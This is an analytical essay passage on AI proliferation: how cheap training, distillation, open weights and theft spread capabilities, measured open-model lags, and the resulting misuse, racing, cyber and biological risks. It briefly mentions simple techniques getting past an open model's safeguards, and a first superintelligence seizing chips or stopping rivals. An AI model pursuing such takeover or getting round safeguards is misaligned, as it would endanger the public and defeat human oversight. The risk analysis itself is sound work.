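This could make chips expensive for small developers, since factories can't increase production quickly. If rental prices tripled, a 100-fold saving in compute would cut the cost of a training run only 33-fold. Prices could rise much further if one chip could do the work of an employee who costs $50 an hour, because businesses would pay nearly that much to rent it. At $50 an hour instead of $2, a run of the size Byrnes has in mind would cost $1.1 million instead of $44,000. Thousands of companies could still afford that, though most individuals couldn't.

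Even then, the first people to use Byrnes's method might pay the old price for chips. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone sells the new kind of AI, so businesses wouldn't yet have bid up prices.

### What a newcomer would still need

Even if the final training run were cheap, a newcomer would have to pay for experiments. If it divided its research computing between final runs and other work as OpenAI did in 2024, a $10 million final run would come with about $94 million of other computing. With MiniMax's division, the figure would be about $34 million. A newcomer copying a published method could spend much less, but would still have to debug its own version.

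Byrnes's breakthrough would remove most of this cost, because every experiment would be a small training run.

Data is another barrier. Today's developers need trillions of tokens of good text, as well as training environments, which are sets of tasks or simulated workplaces where a model can practise and get feedback. Pilz and colleagues point out that whoever owns the best data could have a large advantage even if computing were cheap. The kind of system Byrnes expects wouldn't learn mainly by imitating human text, so it wouldn't need as much of it. But it would have to learn from experience, and someone would have to provide the environment. For programming, that could be an ordinary computer, but it is less clear what would work for running a company.

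Newcomers also need skilled people. Training a model on thousands of chips is difficult engineering, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and any delay leaves some of them idle. Byrnes notes that language models could advance only as fast as companies built huge data centres and trained experts to use them. A method that runs on ten chips would make most of this expertise unnecessary. Newcomers would still need people who understood the new algorithm. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency among developers of small models, which suggests that such knowledge can matter a lot. Byrnes expects researchers to publish their code, which would help.

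More compute could still produce a better system. The critic who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* estimated from the progress of DeepMind's Go programs that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. If the first human-level system cost $44,000 to train, a strongly superhuman one would then cost between $1.3 million and $13 million. The critic expects improvement to be slower in practice around the level of the best humans. If that slower rate applied to the whole range, the cost would be about $1.7 billion, which only the largest companies could pay. Byrnes thinks going from human level to superintelligence would take little extra work, but he doesn't say how much extra compute a training run would need. Tens of thousands of actors might therefore be able to build a human-level system while only a few could build a superintelligence.

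Cheaper training does least to remove the barrier of needing many chips to run many copies of a model. If each copy needs one chip, a company with 100,000 chips can run 100,000 AI workers, while a group with ten chips can run only ten. Pilz and colleagues think the largest companies could use this advantage even after others had matched their models, for example by running many more copies to look for attacks. Byrnes doubts the advantage would protect anyone for long. He thinks the world may already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs when the new method arrives, and that the first superintelligence could steal the chips it needed.

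## How capabilities spread after they are first built

Cheaper training helps only developers who know the training method. Others have to work it out themselves, learn it from somebody, or obtain a model that already has the ability. Reasoning training spread by most of these routes in under a year. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released the full version that December. By July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a Korean model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. The full o1 had scored 75%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI.

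### Rediscovery

OpenAI didn't publish the method it used to train o1. Rivals could learn from its announcement only that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, and that scores kept rising with more training and more reasoning time per question. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Those hints were enough for other companies to reproduce the technique. Eleven weeks later, the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 56% on GPQA Diamond, against 60% for o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement.

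Rivals mainly gained confidence from o1. Laboratories had many ideas for improving reasoning but little evidence about which would work at scale, and o1 let them concentrate their people and chips on one. Ho gives an earlier example from biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than anything before it, and a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design built a rival within seven months. Its version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

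A developer can delay rediscovery by keeping its achievement secret, but then it can't sell the product. Ho points out that there would be some delay even without secrecy, because a rival that understood the method on the first day would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

### What R1 cost

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for o1 is ten times higher, but it is speculative and assumes OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, training would cost about $9 million for R1 and $90 million for o1.

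DeepSeek itself reported lower figures. It said the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million, and later said the reasoning training cost $294,000. Both figures cover only the rental value of the chips during those runs. DeepSeek's total for research computing would be about $26 million if final runs made up the same share of it as at MiniMax, or about $61 million if the share matched OpenAI's. Neither total includes salaries. Ho thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

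A company could copy the idea and add reasoning for $294,000, about a twentieth of what the base model had cost, but only if it already had a strong base model.

### Papers and moving staff

DeepSeek published the method behind R1 along with the model. Within days, researchers at Berkeley spent less than $30 to reproduce the basic effect in a small model, which learned to solve a number puzzle. The small model did not have R1's abilities, but it showed that others could check whether the method worked.

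A company can refuse to publish its research, or publish it late. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. It is harder to stop people from taking what they know to a new job, especially in California, where the law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. In Britain, according to Business Insider, DeepMind has paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. Companies can also tell each employee only part of the method, but this slows the company's research. They can also pay people enough to stay. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

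These routes favour laboratories with little computing less than one might expect, because knowledge also flows to the leaders. Large companies read DeepSeek's papers and hire from universities. Ho cites one economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. That is substantial, but he doubts that a benefit of this size could make up for having a tenth of the computing.

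### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probability a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders using a commercial model usually see only the text it produces, so they train on that text instead, which is now also called distillation. This method requires only a large number of questions and answers, which any customer can collect.

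DeepSeek showed how well this works by using R1 as a teacher. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. AIME and MATH in the table are competition mathematics tests.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
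| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

"Active" parameters are those a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the 32B student needs about a twentieth of the memory. The performance lost in distillation varies by benchmark. Even the smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA Diamond it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

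The fine-tuning itself costs very little. At the usual prices, one pass over DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens takes 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $740, while training the original 14B Qwen model took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $3.5 million. Both the teacher and the original Qwen model were free to download.

Results on a few tests can mislead, so Ho also looked at models meant to do well across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Ho guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold.

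If distillation cut the computing needed fourfold, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing would still need 2.5 times as much as it has. Ho would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities, and he suspects that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in general use. A model also needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings. He concludes that such laboratories probably can't compete at the frontier, though he doesn't rule it out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

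Developers can slow distillation by hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did, and by closing accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of harvesting Claude's answers. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Ho estimates that these amount to perhaps 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train its student models. At $15 per million tokens, that much text would cost $1.5 million. A developer can also sell its best model only to trusted customers, but it then loses the revenue from everybody else.

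### The dispute over Chinese models

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

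In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

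The available evidence fits the second view better. A several-fold saving is large, but it leaves a good part of a tenfold gap unexplained. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, describes another source of help in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026). Leading US laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments, which the sellers later offer to other laboratories at a steep discount. A ban on distillation wouldn't affect these sales.

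It is also hard to prove who copied whom. Investigators can compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and one comparison suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. But the web is full of AI-written text, so a developer can train on a rival's outputs by accident. DeepSeek has said this happened with V3, and denies that R1 was trained on reasoning copied from OpenAI. Ho has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's data.

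### Released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, or parameters, can't take them back. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also can't monitor or ban users. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily.

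So the developer can slow this route only before release, by waiting, publishing a weaker model, or not publishing at all. Companies keep changing their minds about which models to publish. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed at first and offer open versions "eventually". The Chinese company Baidu had been committed to closed models but released one openly after R1's success. Alibaba publishes most of its models and keeps the best ones closed. A few executives could therefore greatly speed up or slow this route, whatever happens to the cost of training.

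### Theft

A thief who wants a finished model has to copy a large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it would take a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, it would take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic began using such limits in 2025. These limits don't help if an insider carries the file out on a disk, or if the developer has already shared it. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

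Ideas and engineering plans take up so little data that a limit on outgoing traffic would hardly delay their theft. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of how its technology worked, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Also in 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

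### How far behind open models are

Together, these routes determine how long only its first developer has a new ability. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day, its researchers identified the open model with the highest score on its capability index, then found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

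The word "significantly" has a large effect on the measured lag. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on a strict comparison Kimi was at least five months behind. But each score has a margin of error of several points, and a test that allows for this may count the two models as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

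*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a newer and simpler measure, the number of days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

AISI has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking, the capability some governments care about most. It gave models 70 short security tasks, matched each open model with a closed one that did about as well, and compared their release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag in AISI's tests had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs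 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the newer lag had stayed roughly the same.

On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), suggests a slightly shorter lag. In April, Anthropic had given only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, as having similarly strong abilities.

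### What fits on a gaming card

Many open-weight models are too large for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far the models that fit on one gaming card lag behind the frontier. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. It can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters if each is compressed to about half a byte, with some room left for the text the model is working on. Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best models of that size and another through the best models of any size, and measured the time between them.

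The lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures based on exams and similar tests, and 12 months on LM Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the 12-month figure may be closer to what a user would notice. Long chains of reasoning also use up memory. With 20,000 tokens in context, the card would have room for only about 25 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's figures.

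That estimate is old for a fast-moving field, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed no newer one in November 2026. The estimate is also about running a model, while Byrnes's claim is about training one.

### Why the real gap may be larger

All these lags are measured from the day a closed model's score becomes public. Suppose a company finishes a model, uses it internally for three months and then releases it, while an open developer publishes its own as soon as training ends. A measured lag of four months would then be a real lag of seven. If the company never releases its best model, that model doesn't appear in the comparison, and outsiders can't distil it.

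Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. Lambert thinks the Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US ones because they want to seem close behind, though he considers their models strong. In his experience, the Chinese models do worse on long tasks. He expects open models to have more trouble keeping up as the frontier moves into fields such as law and accounting, where the training data is more private than computer code.

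A short lag can also mean a big difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. This is compatible with AISI's figure of a four to seven month lag, because closed models had made some of their largest jumps in the spring.

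There is one good reason to think the practical gap has narrowed, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark reflects the period it was made in, so a fixed set of tests misjudges how the gap changes over time. They say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, however well it scored, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. Although Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag grew from three months in 2025 to four in 2026, a model four months behind in 2026 was much more useful than one three months behind in 2025.

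### Falling running costs

An ability also spreads, without anyone having to share secrets, when it gets cheap enough for more people to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

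The price of a given level of capability falls fastest just after someone first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by about fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company can charge a premium until competitors arrive. If so, a company that wants to slow the spread of a capability through falling prices can keep its price high only until a rival appears.

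Other researchers find slower declines. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate that a fixed level of performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. They also looked at open-weight models alone, whose prices stay close to cost because any company can host them. After adjusting for cheaper chips, the remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they credit to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

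Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Newer models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. If each token gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, achieving the best score costs ten times as much as before.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found the same tension across the wider market. With quality held constant, the price of a token fell by about half in a year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used many more tokens. His estimates are sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated yearly rate of price change by two-thirds.

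For a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, the falling price of that ability matters more than the rising cost at the frontier. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 when AI can first do it costs about $77 a year later and $6 the year after. Open models can be cheaper still. In AISI's simulated network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. When attackers and defenders both want the best model, the rising cost at the frontier favours whoever has more money.

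### Whether a simple secret would spread faster

A learning algorithm like the one Byrnes expects might fit in a few pages. It could at first spread more slowly than reasoning training did, and then much faster.

The algorithm would spread most slowly before outsiders knew it existed, because they would have no product to study and no reason to look for it. A small team can also keep a secret better than a large company. If each person who knows it has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that *n* people keep it for *t* years is 0.98^(*nt*). Fifteen people would have a 74% chance of keeping the secret for one year and a 55% chance of keeping it for two. Two hundred people would have only a 2% chance of keeping it for one year. But Byrnes expects the researchers to publish their early work, and anyone who had read it could try to complete the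 algorithm.

Distillation would be of limited use to a rival. A student model trained on the original system's answers might acquire its knowledge, but it would still learn by the older method. If the breakthrough was the ability to keep learning from experience, the student would lack that ability.

Once rivals knew that the method worked, most of today's obstacles would be gone, because they wouldn't need an expensive base model or months of training. They could test a guess about the missing details in weeks on a few chips, and a stolen description of the method would be short enough to email. The transformer is a partial counterexample, since Google published it in full in 2017 and OpenAI took a year to release its first GPT model. But few readers could have known then how much the transformer would matter, whereas a system that could start a company would leave little doubt about its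 importance.

The remaining obstacle would be skill. The academic copy of AlphaFold 2, for example, was clearly worse than the original. Mertens and colleagues found that a typical small developer was 60 times less efficient than Microsoft. If a follower were that much less efficient than the inventor, the $44,000 training run implied by Byrnes's figures would cost the follower $2.6 million. Few individuals could afford that, but thousands of companies could. The inventor's lead would then depend mostly on how long it could hide that it had made a breakthrough.

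## The dangers and benefits of wide access

If Byrnes's figures are right, thousands of companies could eventually afford to train a human-level system. Some people might use one to hurt others on purpose, and some well-meaning developers might lose control of theirs. Competition could make both more likely, because a developer with many close rivals has little time for safety work.

### Misuse, loss of control and competition

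Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and almost none of them have the means. Wide access to superhuman AI could give some of them the means. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if it were easy. If 10,000 randomly chosen people could do it, there would be about a 1% chance that the group included such a person. If 100 million could, the group would include about 100 of them. The real group wouldn't be random, because people who want to do harm would seek the ability, though the first people skilled enough to use a new method would mostly be researchers with careers to protect.

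Screening out criminals would not prevent accidental loss of control, because a well-meaning developer can train a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, by mistake. Each additional developer makes its own choices about rewards, tests and shortcuts, so each adds another chance of this mistake.

Competition limits how long the leader can spend on safety before a rival catches up. If *N* developers each build a superhuman system at a random time within the same ten years, the first will finish, on average, 10/(*N* + 1) years before the second. The average lead is more than three years with two developers, 11 months with ten, and about five weeks with 100. If a cheap new method led all 100 to finish within the same two years, the average lead would be about a week, and a leader that tested its system for a year before using it would almost certainly lose its lead.

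Even careful leaders can take terrible risks in that position. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed it wouldn't. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and that ruling it out would have taken ten more years of study. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead with the test.

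### How the risk grows with the number of developers

Suppose *N* developers each have a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Chance of failure per developer | 5 developers | 50 developers | 1,000 developers | 10,000 developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
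| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The total risk would stay below 10% if five developers each ran a risk of about 2%, but with 10,000 developers, each would have to keep its risk to about one in 95,000. No existing safety method can provide assurance that the risk is that low.

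The developers' chances of failure wouldn't be independent, though, because many would copy the same published method. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method has a flaw that makes every system built with it dangerous, and that nothing else can go wrong. The risk of catastrophe is then 10% whether five developers use it or 10,000. For five developers, that is much lower than the 41% in the table. But if the flaw exists, nobody has a safe system to help contain the dangerous ones.

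Developers also differ in how careful they are. One reckless developer with a 50% chance of failure adds more risk than 500 careful ones with a 0.1% chance each, who together have a 39% chance of at least one failure. Cheap training would probably lead to more reckless developers, and competition could make the careful ones hurry, so *p* might rise along with *N*.

The risk of catastrophe also depends on timing. An early accident that did limited damage might frighten other developers into taking more care. Or the first superhuman system might be so powerful that its owner, or the system itself, could stop anyone from building a second. In that case the risk would depend almost entirely on the first developer's chance of failure, and the other 9,999 developers would matter mainly because competition with them had made the first one rush.

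### The vulnerable-world argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People can't undo an invention, and he thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise policy.

He illustrates this by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of glass and some metal. The physicist who discovered this could try to keep it secret, but others would work it out. Governments could ban the materials, but some people would hide them. Among billions of people, a few hundred would probably each destroy a city, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, so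 only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

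An invention can meet this definition even if it isn't easy to use. If a team of five needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could produce something that killed billions, only one team would have to succeed. Bostrom points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

A cheap recipe for superhuman AI might itself be a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, or it might help people find other black balls faster. But the vulnerable world hypothesis covers all future inventions and sets no date, so it could be true even if cheap AI turned out to be harmless. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The invention of an affordable defence can also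 remove a vulnerability.

Bostrom argues that general protection would require far stronger policing and global governance, and that protection against some inventions would also require real-time surveillance of the whole world. The most serious objection is that a government with those powers could become a permanent tyranny. He acknowledges that his paper leaves out considerations that anyone would have to weigh before drawing policy conclusions from it.

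### When well-meaning people act alone

A group can make a harmful decision even if everyone in it wants the best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where any one of several people can take an action that affects them all. If each relies on their own judgement, the action will happen too often, because the person who most overestimates its benefits decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder often pays too much because they valued the item more highly than everyone else did.

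Suppose several developers have equally capable models, and publishing the weights of any of them would do one unit of net harm. Each developer independently estimates the effect, with a random error whose standard deviation is also one unit. Each then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing is beneficial. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with 20 it is 97%.

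Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support the principle. Scientists who published unpopular discoveries also acted without everyone's consent, and many were right.

The same arithmetic can also support acting alone. If publishing would do one unit of good, a single developer would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, but five would all hold back in only about 1 in 10,000 cases. A world with many independent developers is therefore very unlikely to miss a good idea. The curse is most worrying when a mistake is permanent, as when a developer wrongly publishes weights and can't take them back. A group that wrongly delays publication can still publish next year.

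### Attacks on computers in 2026

Hacking offers the best evidence so far of what happens when a dangerous ability spreads, because open-weight models have become good at it within months of the leading closed ones. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed the wide availability of automated hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Criminals and state-sponsored groups were both using the most popular of these programs, which hackers reportedly used in October to break into the European Commission.

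The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new kinds of tool. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also made them noisy and so easier to detect, though future software might be stealthier. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

These attacks show that open models can make ordinary crime cheaper, but the NCSC didn't say how many attacks depended on them. Attackers would still have had the resold access if all weights had been kept closed.

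Epoch AI's October experiment was a harder test of what an open model can do. Developers of open-source software often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the finished update reaches users. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took about $1,000 of computing to build, and the fastest took 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web page for the attack to succeed.

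The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including the cost of building a realistic offline environment. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome browser and never broke into it, though they think they might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open model. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, the browser's developer, which fixed it on 27 October.

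The model's safeguards never hindered the work, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it stands to gain from this comparison, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with the finding.

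The effects of giving everyone a superhuman hacker are harder to predict. The NCSC's reassurance that basic precautions stop almost all attacks depends on attackers using known weaknesses, and a superhuman system might find new ones in well-defended networks. But a software company with the same system could search its own code before releasing it, and one fix can protect every user. Much would then depend on how quickly users get the fix. If it takes a week to reach them, an attack that takes a month to build will come too late to harm those who update, but one that takes 12 hours will leave them exposed for six and a half days. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

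### Biological risk

AI helps novices much more with biology questions on a computer than it has so far helped them in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

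*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading language models, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

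With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with AI got further through almost every task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models had often given bad advice, which helped explain the result. Some people had taken that result as proof that the need for hands-on skill protects the world from amateurs. On one task, only 29 people in the AI group used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and 12 people succeeded, so as many as 41% of those with a workable plan may have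 managed the hands-on part. The original analysis had made laboratory skill look like the obstacle because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. The 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

The newest models can also score far higher than specialists on tests of expert knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score on a virology test as about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts. The model scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test and did worse on two other biology tests, so SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests fall short of estimating real danger.

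SecureBio's work also shows an advantage of closed models. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its outer filters off, rarely refused one class of dangerous request. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a corrected version that refused every time. If a developer had already published the weights, it could not have corrected the copies people had downloaded.

A superhuman model might give perfect advice, leaving only physical skill, equipment and supplies as obstacles. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. The 2025 trial can't show how strong that safeguard is, because its participants often followed bad advice.

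Even a small improvement in each person's chances could matter if AI also encouraged more people to try. If ten times as many people made an attempt and each was 1.4 times as likely to succeed, there would be 14 times as many successes. The trial measured only the change in each person's chances, not the change in how many people would try.

### The case for wide access

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Selected defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of the NCSC said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed over a thousand flaws in a month. At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation,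 although three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" in attacks.

The 10,000 flaws are evidence for giving defenders access before everyone else. But a programme for selected organisations leaves out most hospitals, schools and small companies, which also need defending. With an open-weight model, a hospital can test its network without sending confidential data to an outside company. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open models, along with adapting them to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research.

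Still, David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable. The NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital can't risk letting one make untested changes to systems its patients depend on.

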